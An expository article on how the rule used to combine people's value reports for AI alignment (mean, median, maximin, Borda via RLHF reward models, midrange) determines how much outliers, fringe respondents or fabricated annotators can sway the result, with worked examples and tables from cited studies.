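# How outliers and fringe respondents sway egalitarian aggregation of values for AI

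## How people's values are collected and combined for an AI system

Many developers want an AI system to act on the values of a broad public, not only their own. They ask people questions and combine the answers by some rule into one target for the system. Because people disagree, the choice of rule determines how much each answer counts. Some rules give every answer a small influence, while others protect whoever the system serves worst. Under the second kind, a single very dissatisfied respondent can decide the outcome, whether that respondent is sincere, careless or fake. The tools for studying this come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and from robust statistics, which deals with estimates from data that may be partly wrong.

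A *value report* is what one respondent tells the system. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many value reports into one target.

### What respondents report

The most familiar way to report values is a survey rating. For example, a respondent rates from 1 to 7 how strongly she agrees that an assistant should volunteer moral opinions.

A set of value weights is more elaborate, with a number for how much each of several values matters to one person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes simulated people by their weights on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The sixteenth-century traditionalists centre on 1.2 for authority and −1.0 for equality, while the twenty-first-century progressives centre on −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality. A negative weight means the person likes an output less the more it expresses that value,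 so two people can pull the target in opposite directions on the same value.

To train language models, developers rely mostly on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two outputs and picks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in their June 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. When annotators rank several outputs, developers often break the ranking up into pairs. These comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so someone who finds the rejected output slightly clumsy and someone who finds it abhorrent leave the same record. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises existing pluralistic methods for generally assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

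### One comparison on its way through training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use people's comparisons to shape a model's behaviour. It starts with a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on example answers (the supervised stage). This model is already a *policy*, meaning it assigns a probability to each possible response to any prompt.

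Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague who lied on her CV. The starting model produces response A, which recommends reporting her, and response B, which declines to advise. An annotator prefers A. The developer stores the prompt, the winner and the loser, and uses many such records to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

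P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the following sum, over all stored comparisons, as small as possible:

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

For a single comparison in which the annotator prefers A, this quantity is 0.69 when the scores are level and 0.13 when A leads by two points, so fitting the comparison raises A's score and lowers B's. An annotator who prefers B has the opposite effect. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose A and there is nothing else to fit, the two effects balance when A leads by log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. At that lead, the formula gives exactly a 70% probability of choosing A.

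In the last stage the developer trains the policy to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average of r − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β weakens the penalty on this movement. If training reaches the exact optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r). If the starting model produced A and B equally often, the trained policy with β = 1 gives A 70% of the time, which happens to match the share of annotators who preferred A. With β = 5 it gives A 98.6% of the time, and B, which 30 annotators preferred, appears in about one response out of seventy. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that strong optimisation can magnify an aggregation error that looked minor when the developer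 fitted the scores.

### Three rules that disagree

*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to fit AI systems to the diverse values of the people they serve instead of to one standard set. Freedman uses three categories that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. A system may cover the whole range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), reproduce the population's distribution of views (distributional pluralism), or let users and operators adjust the values it expresses (steerable pluralism). But representing disagreement does not settle what to do about it, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and population weighting, consensus and protection of the worst served reflect different moral priorities. When a system has to do one thing for everybody, someone must choose a rule for combining their values.

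Here, a respondent's *utility* for an option is the number she gives for how good she thinks it is. The *mean rule* chooses the option with the highest average utility. If respondents report positions on a scale instead, it chooses the average position. The *maximin rule* chooses the option whose lowest utility is highest. *Leximin* does the same, but if the lowest utilities tie, it compares the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on until it finds a difference. In the following invented example, three people use a scale from 0 to 10 to rate three ways of answering the question about the colleague.

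| Option | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean | Lowest | Second lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend reporting her | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 | 9 |
| Decline to advise | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Set out both sides | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |

The mean rule picks the recommendation. The maximin rule rejects it because of Carla's score of 1, and the other two options tie with a lowest score of 3. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of setting out both sides, which leaves Ana and Ben a combined nine points worse off than the recommendation would and Carla two points better off.

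The rules also require different kinds of comparison between people. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, recounts the economist Amartya Sen's analysis that summing utilities requires differences in utility to be comparable between people, whereas a worst-off rule requires levels of utility to be comparable. If Carla is a harsh marker and scores every option one point lower, the mean rule still picks the recommendation, because every option's mean falls by the same amount. Maximin now picks declining to advise, because her score for setting out both sides falls from 3 to 2.

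### Why people want egalitarian rules, and what Rawls and Sen said about them

The basic objection to averages is that they permit any sacrifice of a few people if the many gain enough. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) gives the standard example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as an easily pleased neighbour. Dividing a fixed income to maximise total utility would give the disabled person less money, even though they already get less utility from the same amount. Halpern and colleagues give a milder example for language models, in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first response.

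The best-known argument for attending to the worst off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In his thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts but nothing of their own class, talents or aims. Rawls argues that they would agree first on equal basic liberties, then on fair equality of opportunity together with the *difference principle*, under which economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies the thought experiment to AI and tentatively suggests that people who did not know their own wealth or standing might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. In its strong form, the resulting principle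 would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before it could be called value-aligned.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the form of the rule (MaxMin-RLHF, for instance, trains a model for the group it serves worst), but most of Rawls's argument does not carry over. Rawls compared people by their shares of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, not by how satisfied they were. Sen points out that a rule for raising the lowest utility would give more to people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. Rawls's principle gives people nothing extra for expensive tastes, because he holds them responsible for their own ends. He also holds that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment.

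Rawls's difference principle concerns the life prospects of the worst-off social group, not those of a single individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, the least advantaged are the lowest income class, and Rawls first suggested people on half the median income or those with the income and wealth of unskilled workers. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that all his illustrations use the average expectations of social classes, and it reserves the word "maxmin" for borrowed versions of the principle. The difference principle therefore gives no special standing to whoever reports the greatest dissatisfaction with a chatbot.

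Giving priority to the worst-off group instead of the worst-off individual does less to limit the influence of outliers than it seems to. In *Who are the least advantaged?*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) quote Rawls's statement that the least advantaged are not "literally the worst off individual", and then ask where to draw the line around the group. The line could move with the distribution, for example by following average benefits, so that it always excludes the best off but can include everyone else once the best off have high enough benefits. They prove that, under mild consistency conditions, a principle that gives priority to the group below such a line can never rank an option as more just if it leaves the worst-off person with less. For example, benefits of 1, 99 and 99 cannot rank as more just than benefits of 2, 3 and 4. Trade-offs within the group become possible again if the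 line is fixed, such as at the minimum for a decent life, or if it depends on the lowest benefit level.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later conceded that maximin reasoning alone cannot rule out a mixed scheme that guarantees basic liberties, opportunities and an adequate minimum, and maximises average utility subject to those guarantees. This is because the guarantees protect everyone behind the veil of ignorance from grave risk. His main remaining argument was reciprocity, the idea that the better off should gain only in ways that also benefit the least advantaged.

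Sen disliked the sum of utilities, but he thought leximin was easy to criticise too. It ignores how much is at stake. With two people, leximin ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. It also ignores how many people lose, whether one or a billion. Leximin can't be avoided by giving the worse-off person priority only when her interests conflict with those of exactly one other person, because Sen reports a proof that this rule, under standard conditions, logically entails leximin in full. In another paper of 1979, which Gilardone quotes, he called the worst-off rank "something like a dictator", though not a personal one, since different people can occupy it.

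According to Gilardone, Sen in 1976 found leximin reasonable for combining people's *interests* but unsuitable for combining their *judgements* about what should be done. Much of what developers collect from people consists of such judgements. A respondent who rates an option 0 because it offends her principles has not shown that she would be the worst-off person under it, in Rawls's sense or any other. The case for egalitarian aggregation is much stronger when the reports record interests, as when people say that a system's outputs demean them or don't work in their language.

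### The case for stating the rule openly

RLHF contains an aggregation rule even if nobody chose one. The standard method, which fits a Bradley-Terry model, treats annotators' conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. But a survey by Halpern and colleagues sets out a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score every response separately, this method ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking this way favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Developers who first reduce the labels to majority verdicts get a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. Real reward models also have to generalise from limited features, and the survey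 describes cases where this leads the fitted scores to rank one response higher even though every annotator prefers the other. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find that loss functions also act as aggregation rules well beyond language models, often without any normative scrutiny.

The standard set-up, in which each annotator supplies one comparison, is least suited to egalitarian aims. A population that is indifferent between two responses and a population split between strong opposing preferences both produce a 50-50 result, and no later calculation can tell them apart. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under mild structural conditions. A developer would have to plan for the second comparison before collecting data.

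Freedman argues that pluralistic alignment requires explicit aggregation, which people can audit, debate and adjust, and offers a working design. A small reward model represents each person, a jury of these models ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. The rule can be changed without retraining. A demonstration with simulated annotators from three centuries shows that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule can substantially change the output, but it leaves open whether any real public would accept the result. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to adding up preferences at all, which may not track welfare or what people could accept. They propose that the people affected negotiate norms for each role an AI system fills. This is a serious alternative, but people who negotiate can also hold extreme views, and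 some procedure still has to turn what they say into a decision.

Once a developer has written the rule down, anyone can calculate how far the target moves when one report is replaced with another. An *outlier*, a report far from most others, may come from a *fringe respondent*, a real person who sincerely holds a rare and extreme view. It may also come from somebody who clicked without reading, or from a *fabricated respondent* whom an attacker or a survey cheat invented. The rule treats identical reports the same way, whatever their source.

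## How far one respondent can move an average

Suppose 99 people rate from 0 to 10 how readily an assistant should volunteer moral opinions. A third answer 2, a third 3 and a third 4, so the mean is 3. If one more person answers 10, the mean rises to (99 × 3 + 10) / 100, or 3.07. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted (or the point halfway between the two middle ones), stays at 3.

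A shift of 0.07 is about as large as the error from random sampling. Answers spread like these have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the mean of a random sample of 100 people typically differs from the mean of the whole public by about 0.08. In a survey of 10,000 people, that sampling error would be about 0.008, and a single answer of 10 would move the mean by only 0.0007. One outlier therefore has little effect on the mean of a large survey with a fixed scale.

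### Measuring a respondent's influence

A *sensitivity curve* shows how the result changes as one extra report, x, takes every possible value. If T is the aggregation rule and n is the number of reports including x, *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* defines the curve as:

SC(x) = n × (T(other reports and x) − T(other reports))

*Transforming variables to central normality* (2020) explains that the factor n puts curves for surveys of different sizes on a similar scale. For the mean, the curve is the straight line x − m, where m is the mean of the other reports, so its value at 10 is 7. For the median, the curve is almost flat on either side of the middle. If the 99 answers were spread evenly from 2 to 4, an extra respondent who felt strongly enough to answer 10 would raise the median by 0.01, the same as one who answered 4.

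*Maximum displacement* is the furthest that k replaced reports can move the result. For a given set of reports X:

MD(k) = largest |T(X) − T(X′)| over every X′ that differs from X in at most k reports

In *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) use the term pointwise empirical sensitivity for how far an estimate can move when some of the reports are replaced. With n reports on a scale of width W, replacing one report changes the sum by at most W, so it changes the mean by at most W/n. Replacing k reports changes the mean by at most kW/n. With 100 respondents and a scale from 0 to 10, each person can shift the mean by at most 0.1, and it takes at least ten people to shift it by a whole point.

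The best-known measure is the *breakdown point*. He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

breakdown point = smallest m/n for which replacing m of the n reports can move T(X) without limit

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that can move its result arbitrarily far. The mean's is 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme report can move it any distance. The median's is about 1/2, because the middle report stays within the range of the genuine ones as long as outliers make up less than half of the reports. According to He, no rule can have a breakdown point above 1/2 if shifting every report by the same amount also shifts the result by that amount.

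### Why a rating scale changes the comparison

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n because a single respondent can move it without limit if allowed to report any number. On a form that only accepts scores from 0 to 10, no result can move without limit, so under the strict definition no rule ever breaks down. Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Deepest Voting* when they apply the measure to grades, but they keep it as a rough guide to how sensitive a voting rule is to extreme grades.

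The breakdown point is too rough a guide here because it is the same for rules that behave very differently. The midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest reports, has the same breakdown point as the mean, 1/n, but the single answer of 10 would move it from 3 to 6.

Changing the definition of breakdown doesn't help much. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) mentions that, for an estimate limited to a certain range, breakdown might mean reaching the edge of that range. The mean of answers from 0 to 10 reaches 10 only if everybody answers 10, so its breakdown point would rise from 1/n to 1. The paper warns against relying on the letter of any definition, because it is easy to cheat. Any rule will never break down if its result is cut off at −n and n, but this makes it no more trustworthy.

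Maximum displacement is more informative on a bounded scale, and the median doesn't always do better by that measure. In each of the following invented surveys, one of the 99 respondents changes their report to 10.

| Reports before the change | Report that becomes 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 each at 2, 3 and 4 | a 2 | 3.00 to 3.08 | 3 to 3 |
| 49 at 2, one at 3, 49 at 4 | a 2 | 3.00 to 3.08 | 3 to 4 |
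| 50 at 0, 49 at 10 | a 0 | 4.95 to 5.05 | 0 to 10 |

Replacing k reports can move the median by at most k places along the ordered list. That shift is small where reports are close together and large where there is a gap. In the last row, one respondent moves the median across the whole scale but the mean by only a tenth of a point.

Iverson and colleagues show that one changed report typically moves the median by an amount proportional to 1/n, but they assume reports drawn from a normal distribution, which is densest in the middle. When a question splits the public, there may be almost no reports in the middle. The mean is then steadier than the median, despite its low breakdown point.

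### When nothing limits a report

The comparison changes again if respondents can report any intensity they like, for example as a weight on each value or as a sum of money they would give up. To bring the mean to a target t when the other n − 1 reports average m, one respondent needs to report:

x = n × t − (n − 1) × m

When reports have no upper limit, one respondent can move the mean as far as they like. If 99 others average 3, a report of 503 raises the mean to 8. With more respondents, the same shift only requires a larger number. The mean's breakdown point of 1/n is an accurate warning in this case, and the median's resistance to outliers is very valuable.

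A developer might respond by keeping the reports as they are and cutting the final average off at 0 and 10. Iverson and colleagues prove that cutting off a result in this way never increases its maximum displacement. But it still leaves one person able to reach either end of the scale, in this case by reporting 703. The limit has to apply to each report before the averaging, which is what a rating scale does. (A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme reports, is another option.)

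Limiting reports can understate severe harm, though. If an output mildly annoys most people and ruins one person's livelihood, a scale from 0 to 10 records the ruin as at most ten points. Without the limit, a respondent could report 503, but that number wouldn't show whether they have fifty times as much at stake as anyone else or just want to win.

### Several values at once, and rankings

A respondent often reports several numbers, such as one weight for each of six values. Aubin and colleagues treat each voter's grades for d candidates as a point in d-dimensional space, find the centre of all the voters' points, and elect the candidate with the highest grade at that centre. One way to find a centre is to raise the absolute difference between each grade and the centre's grade for the same candidate to a power p, the *distance exponent*, and choose the centre that minimizes the sum. An exponent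 of 1 gives the median of each candidate's grades, and an exponent of 2 gives the mean.

Choosing between the mean and the median can decide an election. In one example, nine voters grade two candidates from 0 to 1. The second candidate has the higher median, 0.64 to 0.45. But the first has a slightly higher mean, largely because one voter gives the candidates 0.95 and 0.16. Without that voter, the second candidate's mean would lead by 0.57 to 0.49.

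Aubin and colleagues list breakdown points for several kinds of centre:

| Kind of centre | How it works | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Distance exponent 1 | takes the median for each candidate separately | 1/2 |
| Distance exponent above 1 | includes the mean | 1/n |
| Halfspace depth | avoids having few voters on any one side | 1/(d + 1) |
| Projection depth | stays close to the median in every direction | 1/2 |
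| Oja's depth | minimises the volumes of shapes drawn between the centre and the voters | 2/n |

Halfspace depth has a breakdown point of 1/7 for six values, and this falls as developers ask about more values. Projection depth stays at 1/2. However, Aubin and colleagues prove that with halfspace, projection or Oja's depth, a voter who raises a candidate's grade can lower that candidate's result. Taking the median of each value separately avoids this problem but can produce a combination that nobody wants. If three people each put a weight of 1 on a different value and 0 on the other two, the mean gives each value a third, but every median is 0, so a system built on the medians would give no weight to any of them.

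One person's potential influence on the mean also grows with the number of values. If each of d weights has a range of width W, one person can move the mean by a straight-line distance of up to W√d/n. Iverson and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed reports, growth with √d is unavoidable for any estimator about as accurate as the mean. It occurs even when the replacement reports are honest, fresh draws from the same public.

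Rankings have no natural average, and the distance between two rankings is limited. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the single breakdown point with a *breakdown function*. For each amount of change δ, the function gives the smallest share of reports that someone would have to alter to change the result by at least δ. The paper measures change by the share of item pairs that swap order, and applies the function to the Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with respondents on the fewest pairs on average.

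In one example with four items, altering less than 5% of the reports reverses the order of more than half of the pairs. The ranking is most fragile when people are almost indifferent between the items, and hard to shift when nearly everyone submits the same order. Even when people agree on most of the order, a small change can swap two closely ranked items. Goibert and colleagues suggest allowing ties between items whose order a few reports could reverse.

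Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, address the related problem that one outlying ranking can badly distort a maximum-likelihood estimate, the usual statistical method for finding a shared order. Under their rule, c colluding voters out of m, up to a tenth of the total, can shift the estimated order by an amount roughly proportional to c/m, apart from sampling error. Adding options doesn't increase the colluders' effect. The guarantee assumes that the honest voters' rankings are noisy copies of one central ranking, which is reasonable when people are estimating a fact but much less so when they hold different values.

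### The average inside a reward model

Reward modelling contains an average too, although annotators only choose between pairs of outputs. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show where it enters. Let η₁, η₂ and so on be the shares of the comparisons that come from different groups, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that members of those groups prefer response A to response B. If the data carry no group labels, the developer sees only the mixture:

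P = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

Let q be the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. The average training loss for the pair is:

−P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q) = H(P) + KL(P, q)

H(P), the entropy of the annotators' choices, does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals P. The best prediction is therefore the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies.

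Suppose that 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers A 90% of the time, and 20% from a group that prefers A 10% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of all comparisons, and the fitted reward model gives A a lead of log(0.74/0.26), about 1.05 points. A model fitted only to the larger group would put A 2.2 points ahead, and one fitted only to the smaller group would put A 2.2 points behind. The single model predicts neither group well, but it ranks the larger group's favourite first.

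One annotator among n changes the mixture by at most 1/n, as one respondent changes a mean. The effect on the scores can be larger. Going from 70 to 71 supporters among 100 annotators raises A's lead by 0.05 points. If 99 prefer A, the best-fitting lead is 4.6 points, and if all 100 do, there is no best lead, because a larger one always fits better. The first dissenter has an outsized effect on the scores, although the predicted share of people who prefer A falls by only one percentage point. Developers can keep the lead finite by adding a penalty for large scores.

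Chakraborty and colleagues turn the averaging into a general bound, which they call Lemma 1. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, with the list of features having length at most D. If φ is the set of weights that fits the mixture and φᵤ is the set that fits group u alone, then:

distance between φ and φᵤ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / (4D)

The distinctiveness of group u's preferences, ε, is how much further u lies from some comparison group than any other group does. The proof first shows that there is a limit to how fast preference probabilities can change with the weights, so a gap in preferences requires a gap in weights. It then uses the triangle inequality to show that the mixture must lie some distance from group u.

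With two groups, the second step is simple because the mixture lies on the straight line between their preferences. In the example above, the smaller group supplies 20% of the data, so the mixture lies 80% of the way from that group's preferences to the larger group's.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend the bound to the trained policy and call the result an impossibility theorem. That name is too strong, because they compare the trained policy with one tailored to a single group. No shared policy can be best for two groups that want opposite things, whatever the aggregation rule.

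Their experiments show the effect of group size more directly. In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. In a larger test, GPT-4 played the annotators. One group wanted answers an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

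| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the minority's loss of accuracy happens at the first step, where a ratio of two to one pushes it slightly below a coin toss. At ten to one, the model is wrong about the minority's choices more often than right. The majority gains little, going from 0.668 to 0.716. The average in the last column counts both groups equally. Weighted by each group's share of the training data, it would be about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1, so a developer who used the weighted average could easily miss the minority's loss. The annotators were simulated and their wishes were chosen to conflict, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real publics, but the direction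 of the effect matches the derivation.

Each of the n reports in an average has a weight of 1/n, which limits the influence of both a single extreme answer and a small group. If 1% of annotators are vandals, they can move the mixture by at most one percentage point. The same limit applies if the 1% are blind users who need descriptions that everyone else finds tedious. Giving small groups more weight would help the blind users, but it would also help any vandals who could pass for a small group.

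### What comparisons do to strong preferences

The mixture result is exact for a single pair of responses. With many responses, one set of scores usually cannot reproduce every mixed probability, and the best fit gives the Borda ranking. In the proof by Halpern and colleagues, fitting adjusts each response's score until its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher fitted score always means a higher predicted rate, so the two rankings must agree.

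Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how this differs from averaging utilities:

Borda score of a response = average over people of F(utility of the response)

For each person, F is the share of possible responses that she likes less than the one being scored, so her utility becomes a position between 0 and 1 before averaging. Comparisons therefore limit the effect of intensity even more strictly than a rating scale does. One annotator out of n can move a response's Borda score by at most 1/n, however strongly she feels, and her top response counts the same whether she would rate it 10 or 4.

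Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80 users each lose one unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20 users each gain 20 units, mentioning the grants raises average utility by 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning them, and that share would be the same if the 20 users each gained 2,000 units. The researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count in full.

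Their synthetic experiment shows how heavily the method can mark down divisive options. The options run from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals the option's number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people get twice that number and the other half get nothing, so the average utility still equals the option's number. The mean rule would choose option 1, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of the uncontroversial option 0.45. When the researchers trained a model on comparisons of these options, the learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

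The two methods agree under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the learned scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Disagreement about values often breaks this condition because people differ far more over some answers than over others. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

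A Borda count can go against the majority. Suppose that 60 annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda score, or average win rate, is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so it scores 0.7 and comes first, although a majority prefers A. An and Du list this kind of result as a failure of Condorcet consistency, the requirement that an option that beats every other one head to head should win. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF always outputs the response with the highest Borda score, which in this case is B.

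The size of the minority needed to defeat the majority's first choice depends on which responses the developer samples. With one copy of C, B stays ahead until A's supporters exceed two thirds of the annotators. If the sample contains nine rewordings of C, all of which everyone ranks below B, that threshold rises to ten elevenths, or about 91%. Ten annotators out of a hundred could then defeat the first choice of the other ninety, without any of them reporting an extreme view. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers.

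## Minimising the largest disagreement

Averaging gives each of n respondents a weight of 1/n, but it can leave a few people very far from the target. A developer who finds that unacceptable can instead choose the target that minimises the largest disagreement with any respondent. For a single rating, this is the midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest reports. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, propose this approach as the egalitarian end of a family of rules for AI systems, and they try the family on two real surveys.

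### A value system as numbers

Lera-Leri and colleagues represent each respondent's *value system* as a set of numbers. These show how far the respondent thinks each action or policy promotes or harms each value, and how the respondent prioritises the values. The lists of values and actions are the same for everyone. The judgements about actions matter because people can share a value and apply it differently. In the researchers' example, many Western mourners wear black to a funeral to show respect, while mourners in Asian cultures may wear white.

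The researchers then look for a consensus that is as close as possible to everybody's reports. Let xᵢⱼ be respondent i's report on item j, cⱼ the consensus on that item and wᵢ the respondent's weight. The total disagreement is:

D = (sum over all i and j of wᵢ × |xᵢⱼ − cⱼ|^p)^(1/p)

The consensus is the set of numbers c that makes D as small as possible. The researchers solve this problem once for the judgements and once for the priorities.

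The distance exponent p determines how much a distant report counts. Each report in effect pulls the consensus towards itself with a strength proportional to its distance raised to the power p − 1. When p is 1, every report pulls equally hard at any distance, so the consensus settles at the median, where equal numbers pull up and down. When p is 2, the pull is proportional to the distance, and the pulls balance at the mean. As p grows, the most distant reports outweigh the rest. When p is infinite, D is the largest distance, and the midrange minimises it.

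### What the labels mean

The rules' ethical names come from *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016), which derives all three principles from one distance formula. Following this paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and p = infinity "egalitarian". They leave out the Marxian version, which requires equal disagreement for everyone, because it often has no solution.

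The "utilitarian" rule in these results is the median, not the mean, so it barely responds to outliers. The mean is the next rule along, at p = 2. Calling the median utilitarian is accurate if each respondent loses the same amount of utility for every point of distance, because the median then maximises total utility. If utility falls with the square of the distance, the mean maximises total utility.

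The Rawlsian label is looser still, because the formula contains no information about who is worst off. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the label with a town that must choose between a car park and a bike lane. Most residents drive, so p = 1 favours the car park, and they say the fairness principle favours the bike lane because cyclists are the worst-off group. But if the car park is 0 and the bike lane is 1, the midrange is 0.5. If the town can build only one, either choice leaves somebody at a distance of 1, so the rule is indifferent between them.

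### How hard one outlier pulls

Suppose that n − 1 respondents report 0 and one reports 1, all with equal weights. For any p above 1, the pulls balance when:

(n − 1) × c^(p−1) = (1 − c)^(p−1)

Taking the root of both sides and solving for c gives:

c = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)^(1/(p−1)))

The following table shows where the consensus ends up.

| Distance exponent | 100 others | 10,000 others | 1,000,000 others |
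|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Infinity (midrange) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With an exponent of 3, multiplying the number of respondents by 100 reduces the outlier's pull only about tenfold. With an infinite exponent, the number of respondents has no effect on that pull.

The same thing happens on a rating scale. In the earlier survey with 99 answers of 2, 3 or 4 and one of 10, the consensus rises from 3.07 at p = 2 to 3.31 at p = 3. At p = 5 it is 4.31, already higher than all 99 other answers. The midrange is 6, and it would still be 6 if 99 million people had answered 2, 3 or 4. Changing one answer can move the midrange by up to half the width of the scale, however large the survey.

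The size of the minority does not affect the midrange either. If the number of people reporting 1 rises from one to 30 out of 101, the mean rises from 0.01 to 0.30 but the midrange stays at 0.5. One person answering as a joke therefore affects the result as much as a large minority does. Once two respondents have chosen opposite ends of the scale, the midrange stays at the centre whatever anyone else answers.

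### An energy consultation in the Netherlands

In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what mattered to them in future energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or having residents generate their own energy, and gave written reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 795 participants, giving each the same weight.

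An algorithm estimated each participant's ranking of the values, since participants did not rank them directly. For each value, it added up the points the person gave to options where that value seemed relevant to them. In one example, a participant gives the first four options 30, 40, 10 and 20 points, producing scores of 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70 for the five values. The algorithm breaks the tie in favour of a value that the participant mentioned in writing. An outlier in these data could therefore come from an estimation error as well as from an unusual participant.

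The researchers found these consensus positions, where 1 is the highest priority and 5 the lowest:

| Distance exponent | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 (mean) | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
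| Infinity (midrange) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The midrange leaves the municipality with no priorities. If just one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last, its midrange is 3, halfway between the two. Among several hundred people this will happen for almost any value, so a town with different opinions would probably get the same result.

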